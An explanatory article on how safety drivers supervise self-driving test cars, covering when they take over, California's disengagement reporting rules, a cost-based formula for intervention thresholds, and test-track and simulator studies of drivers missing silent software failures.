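# When safety drivers take over: cautious intervention thresholds and the novice-driver comparison in self-driving car testing

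## What safety drivers do and why prototypes are tested on public roads

A safety driver is a trained person who sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car, watches the road while the software drives, and takes control when needed. Companies employ safety drivers because they want to test unfinished software in real traffic, where other road users have not agreed to take part.

Most of a safety driver's work is routine. For example, a test car on a residential street approaches a delivery van stopped at the kerb. The car should move a little to the left, but it edges towards the van. The safety driver steers past by hand and switches the software back on further down the street. Because the driver took over, nobody in the car knows whether the software was about to steer round the van by itself.

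This way of testing rests on two ideas. The first is that the safety driver should take over at any doubt, as this one did and as Google told its drivers to do, and engineers should find out later whether the takeover was necessary. The second is a standard for the risk that remains, since even a careful person will miss some errors. The car and its safety driver together should be no more dangerous to the public than a novice driver, whom society already allows on the road. Early takeovers are supposed to reduce the risk to that level.

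### The software and the person watching it

Waymo (2020), the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, divides the driving task into four questions in its safety report: where the car is, what is around it, what those things will do next, and what the car should do. To locate the car, Waymo's software compares live sensor readings with a detailed three-dimensional map that the company made beforehand. To identify what is around the car, it combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), picking out vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and estimating their speed and heading. It then predicts several possible paths for each of them, and a planning program selects the car's own path, speed and steering. Other developers split the work differently, but any such system has to answer broadly the same questions.

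An error at any of these steps could bring the car too close to the van. The software may have misjudged the position of the van's side by a foot, or wrongly predicted that an oncoming cyclist would need the room. Or the software may have made no error, and the planner chose a gap that is safe but narrower than most people would choose. These cases look much the same to the safety driver, who sees what the car does and has to guess why.

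The engineering body SAE International calls a safety driver an "in-vehicle fallback test driver" in its *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues testing permits, uses "autonomous vehicle test driver". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules the state adopted in April 2026, requires this person to sit in the driver's seat, supervise the car and its software, and be able to take physical control at any time. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules, divides the supervision into watching what is happening around the vehicle, how the steering and brakes are responding, and how the software is reacting to the scene.

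The state also limits who may do the job. A safety driver must have held a valid licence for the previous three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and must have had no drink-driving or drug-driving conviction for ten years. The company must train its safety drivers in the limits of its software and in recovering from hazardous situations, and California DMV asks it to match that training to the maturity of the system. Safety drivers are therefore experienced drivers with good records, which matters when comparing a test car and its safety driver to a teenage driver.

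### Supervised prototypes, driverless cars and driver assistance

SAE sorts driving automation into numbered levels, and the important boundary for testing is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Levels 1 and 2, the car may steer, brake or do both, as with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping, but a human still does part of the driving and supervises the rest. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving, at least under the conditions its makers chose. A Level 3 system can alert a person to take over. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop without a person's help, and a Level 5 system would do so on any road a person could drive.

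These levels describe what the makers are aiming for, not how well the car drives today. A prototype that needs correcting every few miles can still be a Level 4 prototype, and the California DMV states that having a person on board to monitor the car does not change its legal status as an autonomous test vehicle.

From the pavement, a supervised prototype looks like a family car with driver assistance switched on, since in both cases someone sits behind the wheel while the car steers. The family car's owner is a customer with no special training, who has to supervise for as long as the product stays at Level 2. The safety driver works for the developer and is there to catch the errors of a system that the developer means to run with nobody at the wheel. Once the car is driverless, the software must bring it to a stable stop by itself when it cannot continue.

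Companies have some room to choose whether they need a testing permit, since a system that counts as driver assistance doesn't require one. California has reduced that room with a 2026 definition that covers any vehicle designed "with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above. The DMV may judge whether a vehicle meets the definition from a company's demonstrations, other agencies' reports or press coverage.

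Waymo treats human supervision as a temporary stage partly because of its own early tests. In 2012 it tested a Level 3 system that drove in a single freeway lane and needed a person to take over at a moment's notice. Waymo found that people in its internal tests trusted the system too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take control safely. It gives this as an important reason for its commitment to cars that never hand control back to a person. Testing with safety drivers temporarily brings back the same risk, though the company trains these drivers to guard against it.

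### Why simulators, test tracks and recorded drives are not enough

Developers already do most of their testing away from the public. By September 2020, Waymo had driven more than 15 billion miles in simulation and about 20 million on public roads. It tested each new version of its software in simulation, then usually on a private track with its most experienced drivers, then in a few cars on public roads, and only later in the whole fleet. California requires companies to test under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable before they test on those roads.

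Brad Templeton, a long-time writer on self-driving cars, explained why testing on public roads remains necessary in his 2018 essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars*. His objection to simulators is mostly that they struggle to reproduce what a car's sensors would pick up. Simulating a situation, such as where a van and a cyclist are, is fairly easy, but he judged perfect lidar simulation close to impossible and radar simulation nearly as hard. If a simulator gives the software a correct list of objects, the test cannot show whether the software would have missed one of them. Sensor simulation has improved since 2018, so this argument is probably weaker now. A second limit has held up better. Many of the hardest simulated scenes come from real drives, so someone still has to encounter an odd situation before anyone can copy it. Waymo rebuilds difficult encounters from its drives and varies the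 speeds and timings thousands of times. It also draws on crash databases and studies of ordinary driving.

Test tracks have a similar limit. A commenter on Templeton's essay suggested parking a fire engine on a private track and approaching it at various speeds, in darkness and on curves, until the software recognised it reliably. That is a sensible test, but a track can only test the software on hazards that someone has thought to put there.

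Engineers can also test the software on recorded drives, which provide real sensor data. A person drives a car that carries the full set of sensors, and engineers later feed the recording to the software and compare its choices with the human's. Templeton points out that the recording is of little use after the two choices differ. Suppose the human passed the parked van with a metre to spare and the software would have left half a metre. From then on, the recording shows the view from the human's path rather than the software's. It also cannot show whether the van driver, about to open the door, would have noticed the car and waited. To find out what would have happened next, engineers must turn the recording into a simulation, which brings back the sensor problem.

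Michael DeKort, who had worked on military simulation, attacked this reasoning in another comment on the essay. He argued that no company could afford to drive and redrive every dangerous scenario on real roads, that trying would cause thousands of crashes, and that at least 99.99% of the effort should go into simulators built to aerospace standards. He is surely right that nobody can learn about children running into the road by waiting for enough children to do it. But the two sides disagree less than his tone suggests. Two years later, about 99.9% of Waymo's test miles were simulated. The remaining dispute is whether simulation can replace road testing entirely, and even DeKort's figure leaves room for some road testing.

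Developers also need supervised miles before anyone will let them remove the safety driver. Templeton thought nobody would trust a car without a good record on real roads, however well it did in simulation. California law requires a company to drive 50,000 miles in self-driving mode with safety drivers before it can apply to test a driverless car. For a heavy truck, the requirement is 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states.

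Driving 50,000 miles cannot show that a car is safe. By Templeton's rough figures, human drivers have a police-reported accident about once in 500,000 miles and an injury accident once in two million. An ordinary driver would therefore have about a 90% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a police-reported accident, and a somewhat worse self-driving car would have a similar chance. The miles do give engineers corrections to study. Templeton notes that Uber's cars reportedly needed help every 13 miles, or about 3,800 times in 50,000 miles. Google once reported 80,000 miles between corrections, a rate at which 50,000 miles might produce none. Engineers learn most from supervised driving while the software is still poor, which is also when the public depends most on the safety driver.

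Testing with safety drivers is still needed in late 2026, even though some companies have long run cars with nobody in them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release of 28 April, confirms that every manufacturer must begin with a safety driver, go on to driverless testing, and only then apply to run a commercial service. This applies to new entrants and to makers of heavy trucks, which California had kept out of its programme until this year. The rules also open a path for small buses that public bodies or universities operate. A company expanding into new territory must test with safety drivers again, because the supervised miles required for a driverless permit must cover all the places and conditions in which it wants to operate. Even a company that has reached the driverless stage must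 keep a valid permit for testing with safety drivers, or it loses its driverless permit.

### One person or two

Many developers have put a second person in the car. The driver sits behind the wheel and watches the road constantly. The second person, whom companies sometimes call the software operator, mostly watches the software on a screen but looks up often. In the case of the parked van, the operator may be able to see whether the software has detected it, while the driver can only infer this from the car's movement.

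Templeton credits Google with pioneering the two-person crew and traces it to the teams that entered the Grand Challenge, a series of driverless-vehicle contests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2004. He cites no document for this brief account, but it is plausible because Google recruited leading engineers from those teams. The vehicles competed with nobody aboard, so the two-person crews presumably rode in practice runs.

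He gives two further reasons for having two people in the car. The operator can watch the road for a few seconds while the driver looks away or shifts in the seat, and he thinks such tiny breaks help with any monotonous task. Company also makes the hours less dull, so the driver is less likely to drift off. Both reasons seem right, though he offers no measurements. A second person adds a second wage, and California requires only the one in the driver's seat. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had only one person aboard.

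### Takeovers and disengagements

A takeover is when the safety driver assumes control from the software for any reason, such as the van, a road closure, or the end of a shift. A disengagement, in the everyday sense, is any switch out of self-driving mode, including one the software starts itself. The two usually happen together, but a passenger who presses a stop button causes a disengagement without a takeover.

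California gave "disengagement" a narrower meaning. For years the state required every company with a testing permit to file an annual report of its disengagements, including the location of each one, its cause in plain language, who or what initiated it, and the miles each car had driven. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the version in force until this year, counted a switch out of self-driving mode as a disengagement if a failure in the technology was detected, or if safe operation required the safety driver to switch the system off and take immediate manual control. For cars with no driver, it also counted deactivations required for the safety of the occupants, the vehicle or the public. Handing over at the end of a shift did not count.

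The 2026 rules drop these reports because, according to the California DMV, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", but the old text did not require that. The most likely explanation is that companies differed in how they judged the second case, whether safety had really required the takeover. A company that reported every precautionary takeover would look worse than one that reported only near misses.

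Instead of disengagements, companies must now report when a safety driver takes over in response to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction that prevents the software from reliably doing its share of the driving. They must also report hard braking and, for driverless cars, cases where the car gets stuck in a traffic lane. The DMV wants the data to reflect real performance problems "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". It is not obvious whether a company would have to report the takeover near the parked van. The takeover counts if a sensor had degraded, but probably not if the software was working as designed and chose a gap that the safety driver disliked. A company can now tell its safety drivers to take over as readily as they like, and most of those precautionary takeovers will not count as failures it has to report.

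## The instruction to take over on any doubt

Google wrote in its 2015 report to the California DMV that its safety drivers "err on the side of caution" and take control if they have any doubt that it is safe to continue in self-driving mode. Waymo (2016) repeated this rule in its report to the state the following year.

The doubt can come from the test car's behaviour or from a nearby vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Safety drivers may also take over when they have no doubt about safety, to make the ride more comfortable or to smooth the flow of traffic. The driver who steered round the parked van could have done so because the car was drifting towards it, because a cyclist might have been coming the other way, or simply because the gap felt unpleasant. A takeover alone is therefore weak evidence that the software had gone wrong.

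Waymo's cars switched in and out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. For 2016, Waymo reported 124 disengagements to the DMV over about 636,000 miles. It could leave out the rest because the DMV had worded its definition of a disengagement so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement".

Waymo also set a low threshold for the software to hand over control. Its cars ran thousands of checks on themselves every second, and when a check found a fault that might affect safety, the car alerted the safety driver with a distinct sound and visual signal and handed over at once. Most of these handovers followed a lost connection between the main and back-up systems (a broken wire, for example), odd readings from the sensors that track position and acceleration, or anomalies in the monitoring of steering and braking. Templeton's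 *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (Robohub, 2019) explains that modern software checks itself constantly, and that when a check fails, the program usually logs a warning or handles the problem safely. During testing, however, developers would rather hand over to the person first and find out afterwards how serious the fault was.

A test car needs both the software's threshold and the safety driver's, because a driver cannot see a broken wire and the software cannot raise an alarm about a pedestrian it has failed to detect. Engineers can adjust the software's threshold across a whole fleet with an update, but the safety drivers' threshold depends on what each person finds worrying, which probably varies a good deal between drivers.

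Between the 2015 and 2016 reports, the rate at which Waymo's software handed over because of a detected fault fell by 89%, from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles. The rate of reported takeovers by safety drivers fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13, so drivers' share of all disengagements rose from a fifth to about two-thirds. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), which covers all companies' reports for 2022 and 2023, found that humans started 86% of disengagements on average. These figures come from different fleets with different reporting habits, so they do not form a clean trend, but they suggest that the number of reported disengagements came to depend mostly on how readily people took over. The paper notes that some of these drivers acted out of "an abundance of caution", but companies gave distinct descriptions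 in only 4% of the reports, so the number who did so can't be determined from them.

### Why Google did not try to keep the count low

A company whose safety drivers act on every doubt will record more takeovers than one whose drivers hold back. Google accepted this and set its thresholds low because it wanted to gather as much data as it safely could. It wrote that minimising disengagements was not its objective in testing, and Waymo repeated the statement for 2016.

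Each time a safety driver chose to take over, the car automatically recorded the circumstances and flagged them for review. Engineers then studied the recording and the driver's feedback. In *Accelerating the pace of learning*, a blog post that accompanied the 2016 figures, Waymo said it set its thresholds conservatively because it used each disengagement to teach the car. On this view, even a needless takeover has some value, since it marks a moment when a trained observer thought something looked wrong. Otherwise, engineers would have to find that moment among hours of uneventful driving.

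The same blog post included a chart of the disengagement rate falling from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles, which Waymo called a fourfold improvement. This can be consistent with not caring about the count, because a lower rate is a sign of better software if safety drivers were equally cautious in both years and the software's checks were equally strict. But Waymo published nothing that would let an outsider check either condition. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because their drivers may be following different instructions.

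In *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog interpreted Google's 2015 figures as 272 occasions when the technology "failed" and 69 when a test driver felt compelled to step in. Some of those 272 handovers happened only because Google had set its software to hand over control early. Consumer Watchdog fairly pointed out that Google was proposing a car with no steering wheel while its prototypes still needed help. But a company that expects this sort of press release has a reason to ask its safety drivers to intervene less often, which would make its cars more dangerous while improving its reported figures.

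Urmson (2020), in *Defining Progress in 2020*, made a related complaint on behalf of Aurora, the self-driving company he co-founded. He thought disengagement rates meant little because the industry had no clear definition of the term and companies kept moving their tests to harder roads.

### What companies publish about the threshold today

More recent public descriptions are vaguer than Google's was in 2015. Waymo's 2020 safety report describes trained drivers who monitor the system and take control "if needed". Zoox (2025), a robotaxi developer, uses the same phrase in a guide to its Texas test fleet, whose safety operator can take immediate control and pull over. "If needed" could mean anything from slight unease to an imminent crash. The California DMV also leaves the threshold undefined, requiring a test driver who can step in immediately "whenever necessary" for traffic safety. Waymo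 and Zoox may give their drivers a stricter rule in training, but the public cannot tell from these documents.

Aurora has been more specific. Urmson describes "reactionary" takeovers, in which the operator believes something unsafe might happen or just dislikes how the car is driving, which is the same as Google's rule. He gives the example of software that plans a lane change at a bad moment. Aurora also has "policy" takeovers, in which operators always take control before a situation that the software has not yet learned to handle. Operators used to do this before every unprotected left turn, where the car must cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow, but stopped once the company judged the software ready. Because engineers have already decided that the risk is too high, the operator doesn't have to judge it in the moment and has time to take over calmly.

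This rule only works if the operator can take control from the system. In slides for California's transportation commission, Aurora says that the operator's physical inputs override the electronic commands even if the self-driving system fails to disengage. A separate mechanical switch can also return the vehicle's control units to their factory configuration.

Tesla is the hardest case to describe. When it opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its safety monitors sat in the passenger seat. Tesla does not answer questions from the media, so Templeton (2025), in *Tesla Misses Robotaxi Launch Date, Goes With Safety Drivers*, relied on videos to work out what the monitors could do. They kept a finger on the door-handle button, which had probably become a stop button, and the screen offered commands to stop in the lane or pull over. He thought they could also reach over and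 grab the wheel, as a driving instructor might, but Tesla had not confirmed this. These details don't show how much doubt Tesla expects a monitor to have before pressing the button. But the arrangement makes an early takeover less attractive, because a monitor who relies mainly on a stop button may have to halt the car in traffic where a safety driver at the wheel could ease it half a metre to the left.

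### How much doubt is enough

The instruction to take over on any doubt follows from comparing how bad two mistakes are. Suppose the safety driver notices the car edging towards the van and must either take over or leave the software alone. Let p be the probability that the car is about to fail, meaning that it will cause harm unless the safety driver steps in. Let M be how bad a missed takeover is, and F how bad a needless one is. Assume for now that taking over always prevents the harm.

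| | The car was about to fail | The car would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver takes over | 0 | F |
| Safety driver leaves it alone | M | 0 |

Taking over costs F whenever the car would have coped, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving the software alone has an expected cost of p × M. The safety driver should take over when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

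**p > F / (F + M)**

If a missed takeover is 1,000 times as bad as a needless one, a safety driver should take over once the chance that the car will fail reaches 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, the car would have coped about 999 times in 1,000, so a driver who is doing the job properly can be expected to make many needless takeovers.

The figure of 1,000 is an illustration, and the right number depends on what the car might hit. If the worst likely outcome is a scratched door, M might be 100 times F, which gives a threshold of about 1%. If a child is standing at the kerb, M might be a million times F, and a one-in-a-million chance would justify taking over. In principle, a safety driver should therefore take over on less doubt near people than near traffic cones.

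Nobody can feel the difference between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance while driving, so no company could train people to apply the formula directly. "Any doubt" is a usable substitute because a worry strong enough to notice probably corresponds to a risk well above 0.1%, which is reason enough to take over. It doesn't help when a dangerous error causes the safety driver no worry.

The formula also concerns harm, and most driving errors cause none. Templeton pointed out in the Robohub article that human drivers drift out of their lanes and look away from the road all the time, usually without harm. A test car that drifts over the line on an empty road has made an error, yet p may be tiny. A safety driver might still take over, if only to flag the error for the engineers. That would make F smaller than it first appears, or even a small benefit.

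### When the takeover causes the crash

So far, taking over has been perfectly safe. Suppose instead that each takeover has a probability c of causing a crash as bad as the one the safety driver fears, whether or not the car was about to fail. This adds c × M to the expected cost of taking over, and the rule becomes:

**p > (F + cM) / (F + M)**

If M is still 1,000 times F and one takeover in 10,000 causes a crash, the threshold rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. If one in 1,000 does, the threshold doubles to 0.2%, and if one in 100 does, it reaches 1.1%. At that point F has little effect on the threshold, and the safety driver's decision depends mostly on whether the software is more likely to crash the car than a sudden takeover is.

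In October 2018, a crash followed a cautious takeover in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's (2018) collision report, one of its test cars was driving itself at about 21 mph on El Camino Real, a multi-lane road, when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get round a box truck blocking two lanes. The safety driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began to change lanes to the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just pulled into that lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the test car's right rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist reported injuries.

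According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), its software had been tracking both the motorcyclist and the merging car and had correctly predicted what each would do. In Waymo's simulation, the software slowed down and moved over slightly within its own lane, and nobody was hit. This evidence deserves some caution because it comes from Waymo's own simulator, in a post arguing that such crashes are why the world needs self-driving cars. But the claim is modest, since slowing down and staying in lane is a sensible response to someone merging from the left and requires no unusual skill.

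Waymo's two accounts differ on how worried the safety driver was. The collision report makes the takeover sound precautionary, while in the blog post the driver reacted to "what he thought would be a collision". If he really thought that, almost any threshold would have justified taking over, and his mistake was to move into a lane without seeing that someone was in it when he could have braked gently. The probability c depends more on the manoeuvre than on the takeover itself. It is very small for light braking with nobody behind and much larger for a sudden lane change. So safety drivers need instructions on what to do with the controls as well as on when to take over, including the usual advice to learner drivers to check the mirrors before changing lanes.

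### Other costs of a low threshold

Nervous safety drivers can easily get into the habit of braking hard, because it seems the safest thing to do when the car may be about to hit something. But a driver behind who sees an open road ahead of the test car has no reason to expect it to stop, so a needless takeover by braking shifts some of the risk to other road users. Taking over can also help other traffic, and Google mentions traffic flow as a reason to do it. A test car that hesitates at a junction for no visible reason is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard, and an early takeover can get it moving.

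Early takeovers also deprive developers of evidence of how the software would have coped. Templeton regards needless takeovers as an expected result of training people to act whenever they feel uncomfortable, and he thinks a company has to replay each one in simulation to learn what would have happened. Waymo did this, but such simulations rely on assumptions about how other people on the road would have behaved. Drivers tend to leave the software in control in dull conditions, even when it drives badly, so the missing evidence comes mainly from the tense moments that engineers most want to understand.

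Low thresholds could also shape the software. Urmson writes that Aurora's engineers investigate driving they do not like as well as real disengagements, turn reactionary takeovers into virtual tests, and feed examples of good and poor decisions back into the software that plans the car's movements. This is a sensible way to fix faults. But suppose safety drivers regularly take over when the car passes parked vans with a narrow but safe gap. If engineers treat each takeover as a fault, they will teach the car to wait behind vans, and perhaps to block the street. The replay is meant to prevent this by distinguishing the safety driver's discomfort from danger, so a developer with a low threshold depends heavily on the quality of its replays.

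These harms are all far less serious than killing someone, so they raise the threshold for taking over without overturning the rule. Lost evidence and irritated traffic belong in F in the formula. If they made a needless takeover ten times as bad, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, which is still a small doubt.

### Letting the software run on

In 2024 Business Insider reported that test drivers in a Tesla programme called Project Rodeo described feeling pressure to do the opposite of what Google had asked, by letting the software continue when they would rather have taken over. Templeton noted in 2025 that Tesla does not answer media questions, so this is largely the drivers' side of the story. Their recollections are the best evidence of how much pressure they felt, but cannot settle whether Tesla had a written policy or whether particular managers pressured them.

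There is a good argument for waiting, because it preserves evidence that an early takeover destroys and often resolves the doubt. A second later, the car has either moved away from the van or it hasn't. The formula above omits this option because it assumes the safety driver must either take over now or never take over.

Suppose the safety driver can wait a moment and then know for certain whether the car is failing, but a later takeover does not always work. If it works nine times out of ten, waiting has an expected loss of p × 0.1 × M, because harm happens only when the car is failing and the late takeover also fails. Taking over now still has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. If M is 1,000 times F and the takeover itself is again assumed to be safe, the safety driver should act at once only if p is above about 1%, ten times the earlier threshold. If a late takeover works 99 times out of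 100, the threshold is about 9%. If it works only half the time, the threshold falls to 0.2%, so being able to wait helps very little.

The case for waiting depends on how much room is left. At walking pace beside a parked van, a second's delay adds little risk, and a good safety driver could reasonably watch what the software does. At 40 mph the car covers about 18 metres in that second, and if the doubt concerns a pedestrian at the kerb, the car may need that distance to stop. Neither a general instruction to let the software continue nor an instruction to take over on any doubt accounts for this difference, but the errors from taking over on any doubt are mostly needless takeovers.

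Pressure from an employer can also delay a takeover. A test driver who expects criticism for taking over early has a personal F that includes the criticism, and will wait longer than the public would want. The company gets the extra evidence from waiting, while a late takeover may injure a cyclist who never agreed to the test. Developers also have something to lose, and Templeton counts two robotaxi teams that ended after severe incidents with pedestrians. But such incidents are rare, and a manager who wants better recordings this week may give them little weight.

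## Obvious and subtle software failures

Telling safety drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt works only if an error gives them a reason to doubt the car. Some errors are obvious at once, such as when the car sounds an alarm or turns into the wrong road. Others look like normal driving until it is too late to stop. How much protection a safety driver provides therefore depends on the kinds of errors the software tends to make as well as on how careful the driver is.

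In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the self-driving safety engineers Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue that a developer's case for testing on public roads must compare the failures the developer expects with those that human supervisors can handle in practice. Koopman's blog post about the paper, *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), lists three conditions. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, must handle the failure adequately, and must be facing a pattern of failures that suits human supervision, a condition that a company could fail to meet even with excellent drivers.

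### What the safety driver can notice, and when

The easiest failures to handle are those the software alerts the safety driver to. Google's early test cars did this with a red light and a "ding ding", according to Fortune (2016). The driver only has to take the controls, without having to judge anything.

The next kind of failure is a visible wrong action, such as swerving, turning the wrong way into a one-way street or braking hard on an empty road. No alarm sounds, but the safety driver can see and feel that something is wrong. The driver may still have little time to react, particularly if the car swerves towards oncoming traffic.

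A failure to act is harder to spot than a wrong action. The car keeps its speed and path when it should slow down, usually because the software has not recognised something in the road. The 2018 Tempe crash was a failure of this kind. From the driver's seat, it looks the same as normal driving at a steady speed on a straight road.

Some errors do no harm until conditions change. Suppose the software has lost track of a cyclist in the next lane. While the car goes straight, the mistake has no effect and the safety driver cannot see it. If a van then blocks the road ahead and the car moves into the next lane, the safety driver has perhaps a second to respond to an error that began half a minute earlier. Software that misreads red lights would likewise show no fault on a road where every light was green.

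Google sorted the takeovers in its 2015 report by cause, and the categories included perception discrepancies (the software had the scene wrong), unwanted manoeuvres, and wrong predictions of what other road users would do. Engineers need to know the cause to fix the software, but they can't tell from it how much warning the safety driver had. Of these three, only an unwanted manoeuvre is always visible. A perception discrepancy is obvious if the software detects an object that isn't there and the car brakes, but not if the software misses a real object and the car carries on. After a wrong prediction, the car may stop for a cyclist who was never going to turn, or hold its speed towards one who is turning.

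These categories also cover only the errors that led to a takeover. If the software failed to recognise a pedestrian who then stayed on the pavement, the safety driver had no reason to act, so the error does not appear in the report. Published counts of takeovers therefore probably understate subtle failures more than obvious ones.

This may be part of why supervision becomes harder as the software matures, as Koopman and Osyk warn. People pay less attention to a car that rarely errs, but the errors probably change too. Engineers can most easily find and fix the mistakes that every safety driver notices, so a larger share of those that remain will be hard to see.

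### Stopping from 40 mph

Fortune reported that Google's drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to the alerts. A car at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) travels about 15 metres in that time. If the driver then brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, the car travels another 23 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate), for a total of about 38 metres.

Google's average covers only the 272 handovers that the software announced. Without an alert, the safety driver has to notice the hazard, realise that the car is not dealing with it, and decide to act. If this takes 2.5 seconds, the car travels 45 metres before braking begins and stops after 68 metres in total. The 2.5 seconds is illustrative, not measured from safety drivers, though it is close to the 2.4 seconds that the more trusting drivers took in a test-track experiment described below.

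Suppose a stopped car is 50 metres away when the error begins to matter. A safety driver who hears an alert and responds in 0.84 seconds stops with about 12 metres to spare. Another driver, who may be just as skilled and willing to take over, gets no alert and needs 2.5 seconds to respond. That driver starts to brake 5 metres from the stopped car and hits it at about 35 mph.

Experiments on announced handovers often allow far more room than this. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology triggered a takeover request 7 seconds before the collision. A car travelling at 40 mph covers 125 metres in that time. The participants were doing a memory task instead of supervising the car when the request came, but they still had a good deal of time to respond. Such experiments provide little evidence of how well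 people cope with an error that comes without warning.

### Why inaction is hardest to catch

Suppose the test car is approaching a stationary queue at 40 mph, and its software normally slows it at a comfortable 3 m/s². It will begin to brake about 53 metres from the queue. Until then, the safety driver cannot tell from the car's motion whether the software has recognised the queue. Hard braking can still stop the car in time until it is 23 metres away. That leaves the driver 30 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to see that the car is not braking, conclude that it will not, and brake hard.

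The car may also have recognised the queue and be about to brake late. At 4 m/s², which is firm but not alarming, it would start braking 40 metres away, three-quarters of a second after the normal point. A safety driver who wants to know whether the car has recognised the queue has to wait until then.

| What the safety driver does | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over when the car passes its normal braking point | 38 m | Stops 15 m short of the queue |
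| Waits 0.75 seconds to see whether the car will brake late | 25 m | Stops 2 m short |
| Waits a full second | 20 m | Hits the queue at about 13 mph |
| Does not expect an error and takes 2.5 seconds to respond | 9 m | Hits the queue at about 32 mph |

The first three rows assume that the driver responds in Google's 0.84 seconds once he has decided to act. That is generous, because a car's failure to slow down is much harder to notice than a bell.

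A low intervention threshold helps here because the safety driver does not try to work out whether the car will brake late or has failed to detect the queue. If the car has not begun to slow by the normal braking point, the driver brakes. Many of these takeovers will be needless, but the threshold formula shows why they are worth accepting. The driver also has to prepare before there is any sign of trouble, by spotting the queue early, knowing roughly where the car should start slowing, and having a foot ready.

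A safety driver can watch for the car passing the normal braking point without slowing. This method fails if the driver has seen a queue and assumes the car has detected it too, because nothing seems odd until the last moment. Sometimes there is no normal braking point to watch for, since a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may already be closer than the normal braking distance. A developer can also accidentally weaken the signal if its software brakes early for some queues and late for others, because the safety driver gets used to seeing the car pass the point without slowing.

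### Watching the object and hitting it

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested how attentive drivers respond when a car does nothing about an obstacle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom encountered a stationary object. Each of the 76 first spent 30 minutes supervising a car that seemed to drive itself very reliably behind another car, at up to 70 km/h (about 43 mph). Someone else was secretly driving, a method known as a "Wizard of Oz" set-up. The car in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a balloon made to look like a car or a rubbish bag. The test car did not brake, steer or give any warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

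The researchers had told every driver to supervise continuously and intervene when needed, and had warned that the system might not handle some things, such as objects in the lane. Sixty of the drivers had classroom training on this. Reminders during the drive kept most drivers' eyes on the road.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos to see what these drivers did in the last few seconds. Holding the wheel did not protect them. Nine of the 30 drivers required to keep their hands on it crashed, as did 12 of the 46 allowed to take them off. None of the 21 who crashed braked, about half never steered, and a third never touched the wheel.

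Most had also noticed the object in good time. It came into view 11 seconds ahead, as the road went over a crest, and then the car in front hid it again. The typical driver was visibly surprised more than 7 seconds before reaching it, about 4 seconds before the car in front pulled out. So the drivers who crashed had generally seen a hazard but had not concluded that they needed to act.

After the drive, each driver rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. The 46 drivers who reported high trust had all 21 crashes, and the 26 who reported low trust had none. Low-trust drivers typically began to steer about 1.6 seconds after the car in front started to move out, compared with about 2.4 seconds for high-trust drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues caution that this is an association, since people gave their ratings after the event and someone who has just hit a balloon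 car has a reason to say they trusted the system. But the steering times, which come from the videos, fit the explanation that trusting drivers were waiting for the car to act.

Safety drivers would probably do much better than 28%. They see their cars make mistakes every working day, whereas the participants had known the system for half an hour and had never seen it fail. The danger is greatest in situations that a test car handles well. A safety driver whose car has stopped correctly behind several hundred stationary vehicles has good reason to expect it to stop behind the next one, and an instruction to act on any doubt won't help if the driver feels no doubt.

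### Recent experiments on silent failures

Researchers call an error that comes with no warning a silent failure. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and had the car fail silently six times in one drive. In one event a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked vehicle, and in another a parked car pulled out abruptly. Every driver had practised on a silent failure beforehand. The hazard, or some clue to it, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds.

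In 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%, the driver never took over. Even with more time to think than any cut-in would allow, drivers took over late, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 40 mph that leaves 20 metres, and a car braking hard would still hit the hazard at about 15 mph unless the driver steered round it. The researchers paused the simulator and counted the takeover as successful once the driver had turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than a tenth of its travel. So the 85% success rate is the share of events in which drivers responded, and the share in which they would have avoided a crash may be lower. Drivers took over about a second earlier for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones, and more than half a second later at night than by day.

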